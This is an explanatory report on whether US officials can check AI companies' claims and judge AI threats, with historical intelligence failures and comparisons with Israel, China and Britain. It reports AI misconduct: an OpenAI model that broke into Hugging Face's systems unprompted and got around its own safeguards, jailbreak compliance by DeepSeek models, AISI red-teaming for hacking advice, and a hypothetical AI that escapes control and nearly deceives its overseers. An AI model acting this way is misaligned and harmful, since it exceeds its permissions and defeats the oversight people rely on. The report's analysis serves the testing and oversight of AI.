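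Altman called the profile "incendiary" in a long public statement and admitted making many mistakes. TheWrap's account of the statement, *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*, includes no answer to the claim about China.

Officials could check this claim without knowing how to train a model. They asked for a source, as they would with any informant, and looked for the project themselves. They did have to ask about the specific project. In July 2017 China published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, so an official who checked only whether China was investing heavily in AI would have found plenty of evidence and might have believed the rest of the claim.

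It is less clear how thorough the check was. Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan to Pit World* mentions only one official who looked into the claim. Failing to find a secret project is also weak evidence that none exists, unless the searchers would recognize one, for example from its chip purchases or the researchers it hired.

### Anthropic's warnings about Mythos

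In April 2026, while the White House and Anthropic were discussing government access to Claude Mythos Preview, an administration official accused the company of "fear tactics" for warning how much the model could help hackers. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported that the official also said Anthropic was using Mythos to find "friendly ears in the government" and was succeeding. Anthropic had good reason to want allies elsewhere in the government because it was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. But its warning could still be true, and the same official said that the government had a responsibility to evaluate every model.

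Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluated Mythos Preview and published its results the same month. It could work this quickly because it had been building progressively harder hacking tests since 2023. Mythos Preview was the first model to succeed at the simulated corporate attack, which it did in three of ten attempts.

The result partly supports Anthropic's warning, but how large the advance looks depends on the test. On AISI's apprentice-level puzzles, Mythos Preview succeeded more than 85% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's best models and Anthropic's previous one, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?*. It stood out on the long attack. Anthropic could therefore have truthfully reassured officials by citing the puzzles or alarmed them by citing the long attack.

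Ten attempts also give only a rough measure of the model's true success rate. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, so the newer version's higher score could be luck. AISI's second simulation, which imitates an industrial control system, gave better evidence of improvement. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that the newer version completed it in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had failed, but AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the simulation.

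AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so it left open whether the model could attack a well-defended system. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* nevertheless reported that AISI had found the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks." An official who read only that story would have been reassured by something AISI had not found. AISI has since started building tests with active defenses, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

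The simulated attacks also tested only part of what Anthropic had claimed. The company said Mythos was exceptionally good at finding software flaws that people had overlooked, and a deliberately vulnerable network is a poor test of that ability.

In 2017 officials could do much of the checking by asking Altman where the claim came from. If they had asked Anthropic the same question, the company would only have pointed to its own tests, which could not be checked unless someone else ran the model.

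### Warnings that only a developer can give

AI companies can fairly reply that nobody else could have warned the government about Mythos so early. If Anthropic had released the model without saying anything, officials might have learned what it could do from an attack. Altman's planned briefing that July also covered some of OpenAI's failures. Its model had broken into another company's systems, Hugging Face's, without instructions to do so, and had repeatedly got around its own safeguards. A company interested only in sales might have left that out, although the story also makes the model sound powerful. Altman told Axios (2026) that OpenAI wants to be "accurate" and to avoid both "blind optimism" and "doomerism."

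This is a strong argument for listening to companies even when a warning helps their business. If officials dismiss every warning as marketing, companies will stop reporting dangers. But it gives officials less reason to believe any particular warning, because the company still decides which dangers to look for and which results to share with them.

Officials can learn more from a briefing by asking how many attempts the company made, what happened in the failed ones, how much computing power the model had and whether a person helped it. To confirm the answers, they need a tester with access to the model.

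### The government's own testers

An independent evaluation is a test run by people who do not work for the model's developer or depend on the model's sale. The main U.S. civilian body that can run one is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, formerly called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Its 2026 budget would pay for roughly 33 people at the costs the Institute for Progress assumed, though its actual staff could be larger or smaller. Officials at its parent agency said that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), so CAISI's staff can't simply apply a standard test to each new model. And since CAISI has stopped publishing its research, an official elsewhere in the government may have no CAISI findings to compare with a company's briefing.

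To check hacking ability, officials have the separate program built around the NSA's classified benchmark. President Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until August 1, to design the program. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will count as a covered frontier model. If it will, the developer may give the government access first and work with officials to choose which trusted partners also get it early. The order rules out any licensing requirement, so the program itself gives officials no power to block a release.

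Officials can use the benchmark to measure a model's hacking skills without relying on a demonstration. But it covers only "advanced cyber capabilities," so the CIA can't use it to check whether a model summarizes reports accurately, nor can the Pentagon use it to check a company's claims about saving time.

Outsiders have few ways of judging how well the program works. Defense One reported that when the NSA's deputy director discussed it in August, he did not say which companies were taking part. VandeHei (2026) compared the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime" in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*.

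Earlier talks between officials and OpenAI were just as hard to assess. In July, before the program was due to be ready, Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during discussions with the administration about its GPT-5.6 models, but did not say what they were, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). The officials included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who both came from finance and presumably needed technical staff to advise them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether those staff found a serious fault or OpenAI made concessions that mattered little to it.

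The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. It recommends that the Pentagon bring in federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't rely on AI developers for money. Agencies would still make the final decision.

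The extra review would take time, and the centers depend on government contracts, so they might hesitate to contradict the agency that pays them. They would still be more likely than the NSA's own staff to notice a badly designed test. The NSA's benchmark would miss dangerous models if its threshold were set too high, and would waste scarce testers' time on harmless ones if it were set too low.

### The Pentagon's operational test office

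The Pentagon's independent Operational Test and Evaluation office judges whether new weapons work as intended before troops receive them. It could be a valuable check on companies' claims about military AI, because software that works in a laboratory may fail in a vehicle when the radio link is poor and an enemy is trying to fool the cameras.

In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support within seven days. By September it was back up to 45 posts, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, which summarizes a June 2026 GAO report. The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, but it had nearly four programs for each civilian post, up from about two before the cuts.

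Some programs left the list for ordinary reasons, such as finishing testing or being cancelled. But the office also lost the directorate that handled emerging technologies, and staff told GAO they now often covered weapons outside their background. New cyber and space units filled their positions faster than most of the office, and some of their specialists may be able to help with AI.

The gap is widest for systems the military wants quickly. By February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 projects on a fast-track purchasing route, which the law does not explicitly place under its authority. Its staff warned that the military services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. Hegseth has defended this trade-off in general, saying the Pentagon means to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

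He has a point, since troops may die waiting for a weapon to finish testing. But if a company has exaggerated what its system can do and nobody tests it first, troops will discover the problem when they use it. GAO identified this as a danger but did not report a confirmed case.

### Thirteen AI purchases

Specialist testers will never examine many of the AI systems that agencies buy, so purchasing officials have to check the companies' claims themselves. For its April 2026 report, GAO examined 13 AI purchases in depth. The Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security made four each, the Department of Veterans Affairs three, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, two. GAO chose the purchases for variety, so they can't be used to estimate how common any problem is.

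Officials at all four agencies, and at the Commerce Department, said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists. Their agreement partly reflects GAO's method, which was to select problems that most of the agencies had raised and then confirm them with the others. At Veterans Affairs, for example, a team struggled to decide how to compare bids because it lacked technical expertise. CISA officials needed data scientists and cybersecurity experts to oversee the supplier of a system that detects unusual network activity, and trouble getting those experts delayed the work.

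An agency that has never said what it wants a tool to do will have trouble showing that the tool falls short. GSA, for example, bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor offered as an extra a chatbot that GSA hadn't asked for. The Pentagon first funded Project Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology quickly, and officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency later found that they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. The agency's officials are now adding performance measures before awarding the next contracts.

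An agency that buys in a hurry can also lose the right to require testing. To meet a deadline, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to buy software that helps towns plan for disasters. Under that contract, it could not make the vendor test the software after the award.

Even a good test of a model can miss the quality of the vendor's service. Officials who ran some of the most sophisticated systems in the sample told GAO that results depended more on that service than on the underlying algorithm. To assess it, buyers would have to talk to the vendor's other customers or run a long trial.

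Officials can evaluate some offers with arithmetic alone. The Army received proposals to charge about $300,000 per vehicle per year for AI that improves targeting in a new infantry combat vehicle. Officials calculated that the license fees alone would exceed $500 million a year and turned them down.

Other checks take more preparation but no knowledge of how to build a model. The White House budget office tells agencies to test AI before buying it, using data that the vendor can't see and that resembles what the system will handle. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, for example, could set aside a few hundred old satellite images whose contents its analysts have already confirmed, and run every bidder's model on them. GSA already tests leading models repeatedly to see whether new versions justify their higher prices. Tests like these can show how often a model fails at the agency's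 work, but not whether it could hack a power company.

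## Whether expertise gaps distort threat assessments

Intelligence analysts can seldom test a foreign weapon or an unreleased Chinese AI model the way a buyer can test a vendor's model on held-back images. They have to infer what it can do from photographs, purchases, intercepted messages and boasts. Analysts who don't understand the technology presumably make worse inferences, but it is hard to show that a lack of expertise made a particular threat assessment wrong, because assessments also go wrong for other reasons.

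### Three ways it could happen

Analysts may fail to recognize a signal. For example, a Chinese laboratory might publish a cheaper way to train models, and an analyst might file the paper without seeing its importance. An investigator could check for this by giving the old files to specialists who don't know what happened next. If they pick out the paper, the agency had the information but lacked someone who understood it.

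Analysts may also judge a country's AI ability by what is easy to count, such as research papers, patents or chips. These totals give some indication of ability, but a laboratory with 20,000 chips can train a better model than one with 50,000. Evidence of this error would be a series of estimates that rose and fell with the totals and were wrong when the totals diverged from actual ability.

Officials who lack technical expertise may also believe people who have a stake in the answer, such as a company that wants a contract or a foreign leader who is bluffing. Their errors should then lean toward what the source wants them to believe. Officials can avoid this mistake by asking for proof. Those who heard Sam Altman's 2017 claim about a secret Chinese project asked for it and never got it.

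Even when an investigator finds one of these errors, a shortage of experts may not be the cause. Other explanations would leave different traces:

| Cause | What an investigator should find |
|---|---|
| Missing expertise | Specialists with the same information reach a better answer |
| Poor data | Specialists do no better until new information arrives |
| Politics | The judgment, or how leaders present it, changes without new evidence |
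| Real uncertainty | Well-informed specialists still disagree |

Two older cases are useful because specialists did examine the same information at the time.

### Iraq's aluminum tubes

In March 2001 American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a strong aluminum alloy. The CIA thought they were rotors for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for 81-millimeter rockets. In October 2002 most of the agencies judged in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program and that the tubes were "compelling evidence" of it. The United States invaded Iraq five months later. Investigators later found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild the program after 1991 and that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes.

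The WMD Commission, a presidential panel, examined the error in 2005. Its *Case Study* called the dispute "largely a technical one, where the critical facts were known or knowable." A centrifuge rotor must be wide enough for the gas to flow properly, with walls that are not too thick. Centrifuge specialists at the Energy Department concluded that these tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick. The department's Oak Ridge laboratory found that the tubes could enrich uranium, but badly. A prototype Iraq had built before the 1991 Gulf War was four to five times as effective.

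Centrifuges made from the tubes Iraq was trying to buy would have worked so poorly that it would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of them to make one bomb a year. Iraq sought enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges. The Energy Department pointed out that no country secretly pursuing a bomb had ever run that many.

The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to international inspectors in 1996, and the Energy Department had circulated those dimensions in August 2001. The estimate cited Iraq's willingness to pay up to $17.50 per tube as a sign of the tubes' importance, but the price also had an innocent explanation, since an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a less precise version.

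The CIA's view prevailed partly because the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, supported it. The center's analysts said that the tubes would make poor rocket bodies. But the center had its own gaps in expertise. Its two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket, and the center did not realize that lightweight rockets typically use this alloy, although fourteen other countries used it in theirs.

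The CIA's assumptions also distorted its assessment of Iraq's aluminum tubes. In 1991 the intelligence agencies had been shocked to discover how close Iraq was to a nuclear bomb, and they did not want to be fooled again. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story and treated it as further evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The CIA refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

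Energy Department analysts were "effectively shut out of the process," according to Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*. The CIA hired contractors to spin the tubes at high speed without asking for the department's help. A CIA analyst later told Senate investigators that the agency had paid for the tests and was trying to prove some things with them.

The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that the information available at the time pointed to rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. It called the Army center's work a "serious lapse," and the presidential commission agreed. The commission blamed thin intelligence and poor methods, and found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments.

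Politics had more effect on what the public heard. In a December 2003 paper, the Institute for Science and International Security argued that senior officials first presented the claim as if nobody disagreed with it because they needed support for the war (ISIS 2003). Several government analysts said they were under pressure not to speak publicly. That doesn't contradict the commission, since officials can silence a dissenter without changing anyone's analysis.

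The Energy Department's record was also mixed. It agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, relying partly on reports about uranium from Niger that turned out to be based on forged documents. Its analyst admitted to the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise. The State Department's intelligence bureau came closer to the truth. Brookings noted that the bureau added little technical analysis of its own, but it deferred to the Energy Department on the tubes and doubted the rest of the case.

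More centrifuge specialists at the Energy Department would probably not have changed the estimate, because the department was already right about the tubes. A better-informed rocket analyst at the Army center might have changed it, because the CIA relied on the center's support. The State Department's bureau did well because it knew whose technical judgment to trust and when to stop trusting it.

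### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. Many Americans came to believe that it would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. Parkinson and Potter, in the CIA history *Closing the Missile Gap*, compared the forecasts in an estimate approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviets really had:

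| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Forecast by most agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The main forecast of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Some of the reasoning behind it resembles the errors that people now fear in AI assessments. Analysts inferred how many missiles Soviet leaders wanted from how many their factories could make, assuming one factory's output for the low end of the range and two factories' output for the high end. In February 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. A CIA paper that June accepted this as fact, even though Khrushchev had an interest in being believed.

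U.S. agencies had people who understood missiles. In August 1959 the CIA consulted a panel that included the heads of the Army's and Navy's missile programs. The panel was right about the weight of the Soviet ICBM and its warhead, and it noticed that the Soviets were testing too slowly for a crash program. It still thought they could have as many as 400 to 500 missiles in service by late 1962. The panel did not know that Soviet leaders had decided to deploy very few of their cumbersome first ICBM, and its members could not have learned of that decision from their knowledge of engineering.

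Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, reported in February 1960 that the equivalent of only 10 to 12 full-time analysts were trying to locate Soviet ICBMs. He thought that doubling or tripling that number would probably not speed up progress much over the next year or two. Inlow was defending his branch after a bruising Senate hearing, but he had a good argument, because nobody had yet identified a Soviet launch site.

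Better photographs ended the error. They came from satellites and aircraft, including the U-2 that Killian's panel had championed, according to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* By September 1961 the agencies had identified three missile complexes under construction. In *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), they attributed a "sharp downward revision" to new information and put current Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers. That was still too high, but their new forecast of 75 to 125 for mid-1963 included the true figure of 91. The Air Force had the same evidence but believed that the Soviets already had about 50 launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963.

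Poor data can't fully explain the errors in the American estimates. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but started from different assumptions, and they made better estimates of the Soviet ICBM force, though they did poorly on medium-range missiles. The CIA's *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) played down the agency's part in the affair. It held that the estimates had contributed to the crisis but hadn't caused it, and it partly blamed the public habit of comparing estimated Soviet programs with planned American ones.

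### DeepSeek's models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned at length before answering. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Many commentators focused on DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million for training the model R1 was built on, but that figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments.

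Some experts were calmer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the existing trend. Anthropic competed with DeepSeek, and Amodei was arguing for tighter chip export controls, so officials had reason to discount his view as well. These public remarks don't show what intelligence analysts were telling the president.

The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, published its evaluation that September, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates." CAISI had tested R1 and two later DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared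 with 8% for the American models.

The evaluation can't show who was right in January, because the American models it tested included GPT-5, which OpenAI didn't release until August. A fair test of the first reactions would compare R1 with the American models available in January 2025. Lutnick's boast also shows that government experts can work for an interested party. CAISI's own findings were more balanced, since it also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

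CAISI's test of a later model is better evidence of what experts can add. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some of them were not public. On a well-known public test of scientific knowledge, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%.

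CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science test, so that result at least was genuine. An official who checked only whether DeepSeek's published numbers were accurate might have concluded that China had almost caught up.

Conclusions like these go out of date quickly. In September 2025, CAISI found an American model that performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average. By the following April, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

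CAISI treated a model from Z.ai, another Chinese developer, similarly. It set Z.ai's results beside its own and noted that Z.ai had published no results on whether attackers could hijack the model.

These evaluations show that experts can correct a company's claims, but not that any intelligence agency had accepted DeepSeek's claims. They also cover only models that CAISI could obtain, so they help little in judging what Chinese laboratories have not released or how the Chinese military uses AI.

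### The 2026 threat assessment

The intelligence agencies published their annual unclassified assessment of threats to the United States on March 18, 2026 (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). They called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China the "most capable competitor" (Defense One, *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report*, 2026). They gave AI far more space than in 2024 or 2025 and described it mainly as making other threats worse. They noted that militaries had used AI to help choose targets in recent wars, and warned about the risks of autonomy. Kozlowskyj (*2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, 2026) concluded that the agencies now see AI, quantum computing and advanced chips as the main components of national power.

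In discussing China's adoption of AI, the agencies pointed to its "sizable talent pool, extensive datasets, government funding" and foreign partnerships. These are all inputs, and most are fairly easy to count, but they don't show how good China's models are or whether its army can use them. This fits the worry that agencies focus on what is easy to count. However, a short public document is weak evidence, because the classified version may contain judgments that are much harder to make.

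Defense One criticized the agencies' 2026 assessment for leaving out any meaningful discussion of AI in election interference, disinformation and the spread of autocracy. In 2024 the agencies had warned that governments were likely to use generative AI to repress critics abroad, and senior officials had told Congress that it would make election interference easier. The day before the assessment came out, the European Union's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said that AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level."

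Politics is a more plausible explanation for this omission than ignorance, since the agencies had discussed the subject two years earlier. The Trump administration had closed a State Department office that worked on disinformation and had pressed social media companies to stop moderating content. In her written statement, Gabbard (2026), then the director of national intelligence, invoked the president's National Security Strategy and described the assessment as "following the structure of priorities" already laid out. But Defense One cited no order to drop the subject, and the agencies may have thought other threats were more pressing.

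Nobody has shown publicly that a lack of AI expertise made an American threat assessment wrong. The apparent shortage of analysts who can judge foreign AI makes such an error more likely, which is a reason to look for one. The agencies could do this without publishing secrets by comparing their 2023 and 2024 forecasts of Chinese models with what CAISI later measured, then asking specialists whether the information available at the time supported a better forecast.

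### Detecting an AI emergency

An agency also needs to notice a threat in time to respond. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the federal government could do this in three hypothetical emergencies. In one, an AI system escapes human control. In another, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of it. In the third, users get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

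The loss-of-control scenario begins inside a company whose new system is making its research ten times faster. Tests show the system is nearly able to deceive the people who oversee it, but the company keeps using it because it fears a less careful competitor. Some employees are alarmed and don't know which official to tell. National security officials have heard that AI might start to improve itself rapidly, but they consider other threats more urgent.

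Wasil and colleagues concluded that there were "critical gaps in threat detection." They wanted officials to interview AI companies' staff regularly, place auditors inside the companies, and hold emergency drills. They also wanted the government to hire people who can forecast what models will be able to do, which is a different skill from building them.

The study is a thought experiment, so it can't show how often officials would miss a real warning. It assumes, among other things, that AI could speed up its own development and that companies might be unable to control the goals of their systems. It argues only that this is plausible enough to prepare for. Even in its scenario, the officials' main problem is that the evidence is inside a company. An agency full of AI researchers would have the same problem if nobody at the company alerted it.

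The government has closed some of these gaps since 2024. CAISI's agreements with developers and the NSA's classified benchmark let government testers see some models before release, but neither would necessarily reveal a system that a company uses only for its own research.

In October 2026 the White House also created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The report is therefore due around the start of February 2027. Because of the cuts to Clayton's office, the task force will have to get much of its technical knowledge from other agencies or from AI companies.

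A company's own employees would probably still be the first to notice an emergency. Wasil and colleagues recommended giving them a telephone hotline staffed by people trained to recognize an AI emergency. The hotline would cost much less than a new team of evaluators.

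## How Israel, China and the United Kingdom staff technical work

American agencies have to persuade technical people to work for them, while Israel can draft them at 18. China's Communist Party can direct universities to serve its armed forces and put heavy pressure on companies. Britain can do neither, so it set up a small institute to test AI models and paid its staff far more than ordinary civil servants. All three countries still have expertise gaps, but in different areas.

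### Israel's conscripts and reservists

Most Jewish Israelis must do military service, usually for two to three years. The army can therefore test a large share of each year's school-leavers before any company hires them, and its technical units get an early choice. Unit 8200, which intercepts communications and breaks into computer networks for military intelligence, looks for teenagers who learn quickly and are good at mathematics, programming or languages. It trains them and soon assigns them to real operations. Most leave in their early twenties, and many then found or join technology companies.

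Few 19-year-old conscripts have trained a large model, so the unit starts with raw ability. It then loses most of each cohort soon after they become good at the job. Talpiot, a much smaller program, keeps people longer. Two professors proposed it after Egypt and Syria's surprise attack on Israel in October 1973, and it began in 1979. Each year it takes a few dozen recruits, who study physics, mathematics and computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem for about three years and train with different branches of the military. They must then serve about six more years, mostly in research and development.

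Talpiot's nine-year commitment gives the Israeli military far more use of a specialist than a one- or two-year American fellowship does. Its graduates also know both the science and the mission. But the program admits only a few dozen people a year, and they go on to work on everything from missiles to satellites, so only some of them will know much about AI.

Many former Israeli soldiers remain liable for reserve duty into their forties, which brings knowledge from industry back into the military. The New York Times reported in April 2025 that reservists who worked for Google, Microsoft and Meta had worked with soldiers from Unit 8200 to build AI tools, including an Arabic-language model, during the war in Gaza. A reservist returning to an old unit brings current commercial experience and already knows its people and security rules. Members of the planned American AI reserve might have neither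 advantage when an emergency begins.

The reserve system also has drawbacks. Employers lose engineers for months during a long war. When the army considers buying from Google, a reservist who works there has the same conflict of interest as any borrowed expert. A reservist called up by law also has less freedom to refuse a project than a consultant.

Despite its talent, Israel was slow to organize its AI work. In February 2023, the Israel Ministry of Defense announced plans for a central office (*New IMoD Directorate will be Established to Lead Israel's Revolution in AI*, 2023). The office opened 22 months later, on December 31, 2024, as the AI and Autonomy Administration. According to the ministry's *Israel MOD Establishes AI and Autonomy Administration* (2025), it is the ministry's first new administration in over two decades and brings together experts from military technology units, universities,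 defense companies and start-ups.

Eyal Zamir started the administration when he was the ministry's director general. He now commands the armed forces and has planned a separate military branch for unmanned systems and AI, which he said would open by early December 2026, according to CTech's *IDF to create new branch for AI and autonomous warfare*. Both projects depended heavily on his interest, so, like the Pentagon's AI office, they may be tested when a leader with other priorities takes over.

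### The failure of October 7

On October 7, 2023, Hamas fighters broke through the fence around Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's plan for such an attack more than a year earlier, The New York Times reported that autumn. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200 warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

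Few intelligence organizations had more technical talent than Israel's Unit 8200. Yossi Sariel, who commanded the unit until he resigned in 2024, had written a book about combining human and machine intelligence.

The analyst had much the same information as the officers who rejected the warning, but reached a better conclusion. The officers lacked a sound understanding of Hamas, which more machine-learning engineers could not have given them. Senior officers believed that Hamas did not want a full-scale war and could not carry out such a large attack, so they explained away evidence that it was preparing one. CIA analysts made a similar mistake when they treated Iraq's innocent explanation of its aluminum tubes as a cover story.

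Some Israeli critics go further and argue that Unit 8200's enthusiasm for technology drew attention away from Arabic speakers and ordinary listening. The Times reported soon after the attack that Israel had stopped monitoring Hamas fighters' handheld radios because it thought this was a waste of effort. That supports the critics, but one decision about radios can't establish that investment in technology caused the wider failure. It is safer to conclude that recruiting excellent engineers doesn't prevent an agency from misjudging an enemy.

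### China's military universities and private suppliers

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), train many of their own technical officers. School-leavers enter military universities through the national entrance examination. The best known for technology is the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha, which developed the Tianhe supercomputers. Its graduates become officers, and some stay to do research or teach. Specialists with academic careers in uniform can work on the same subject for decades, which is difficult in the American military because it rotates its officers.

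The PLA also recruits from civilian universities. It used to sponsor "national defense students," who agreed as teenagers to serve after graduating, but it stopped admitting them in 2017 and turned to hiring graduates. Since 2018 it has used a national examination to recruit civilian employees, who work in research, engineering, teaching and medicine without becoming soldiers. They can join already trained and stay in one job longer than an officer might.

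In China, knowledge comes back from industry mainly through "military-civil fusion," the policy of making civilian research, companies and people useful to the armed forces, and military work useful to civilians. Xi Jinping has led the party commission in charge of the policy since 2017. It lets a university laboratory work on a military problem while its members publish civilian papers, and lets a company that makes commercial drones sell a version to the army.

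Even so, the PLA has to buy much of its AI, as the Pentagon does. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), CSET, the Georgetown research center, examined 343 of the PLA's AI contracts from 2020. Most suppliers were private technology companies founded since 2010, not the old state-owned arms makers. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) examined 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defense groups and research institutes were prominent among the winners, but roughly three-quarters of the organizations that won more than one contract reported no state ownership.

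These findings weaken the idea that state control gives the PLA all the expertise it wants. A Chinese officer who buys image-recognition software from a young company also has to judge whether the seller's claims are true. The party can press a company to cooperate, but it can't easily make the company's best engineers care about the project, and they can probably earn much more at a commercial AI laboratory than at a military one.

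Chinese military writers are often frank about their shortages. Since about 2015 they have used the slogan "five incapables" for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Dennis Blasko, a former American military attaché in Beijing, collected such criticism in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019). On AI, CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviewed dozens of journal articles in which Chinese defense experts worried about problems that take skilled people to fix: poor data, insecure networks, inadequate testing and results that commanders might not be able to trust.

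It is hard to know how much weight to give such articles. The party encourages officers to criticize shortcomings so that troops train harder, and a researcher who describes a serious gap may hope for money to fill it. Writers also have good reason to blame unnamed commanders and spare the party's leaders. The "five incapables" apply to some officers, but nobody outside the PLA knows how many.

Procurement records are less open to exaggeration, but they list purchases, not vacancies. A unit that hires a company to maintain a model may have nobody who can do it, or its engineers may be busy with more sensitive work. The most secret contracts don't appear in public databases, so the records probably understate the work of military laboratories and trusted state firms.

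Political control may also make Chinese experts less useful. Since 2023 the party has removed many senior officers, including former heads of the department that buys weapons, mostly on corruption charges. Some were probably corrupt, but an engineer who finds that a favored system doesn't work now has to consider who approved it, and may decide to say nothing.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

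Britain put its best-known AI experts in a civilian body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of the science department and has more than 100 technical staff. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, according to AISI. Staff test models for dangerous abilities, try to break their safeguards and research AI safety. In 2026 AISI's red team, the staff who simulate attacks, took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The team reports such failures to the company, which tries to fix them.

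The institute can pay more than the ordinary salary scale allows by adding a "technical allowance" to base pay. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an undated job advertisement, lists technical salaries from £65,000 to £145,000. The top salary consists of a £74,605 base and a £70,395 allowance. At that level, the employer also contributes about £21,600 a year to the employee's pension, which is 28.97% of the base alone.

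A salary of £145,000 is about $195,000, slightly less than the top of the American General Schedule. AISI has therefore hired its staff without paying more than American agencies, and The Star reports that many of those staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. This is the best evidence so far that interesting work can make up for a large loss of pay, at least for about a hundred people for a few years.

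The institute can also hire people whom an American agency would have to turn away. It advertises that it may be able to offer jobs to applicants of any nationality, and Xander Davies, who leads the red team, is a 25-year-old American. Applicants need only basic security screening, so a researcher who has just moved to London could start testing models, though the institute has a "strong preference" for people who can get a counter-terrorist check. According to AISI, the next levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain. The highest level, normally needed to see the most secret intelligence about who might misuse the models, usually requires ten or more.

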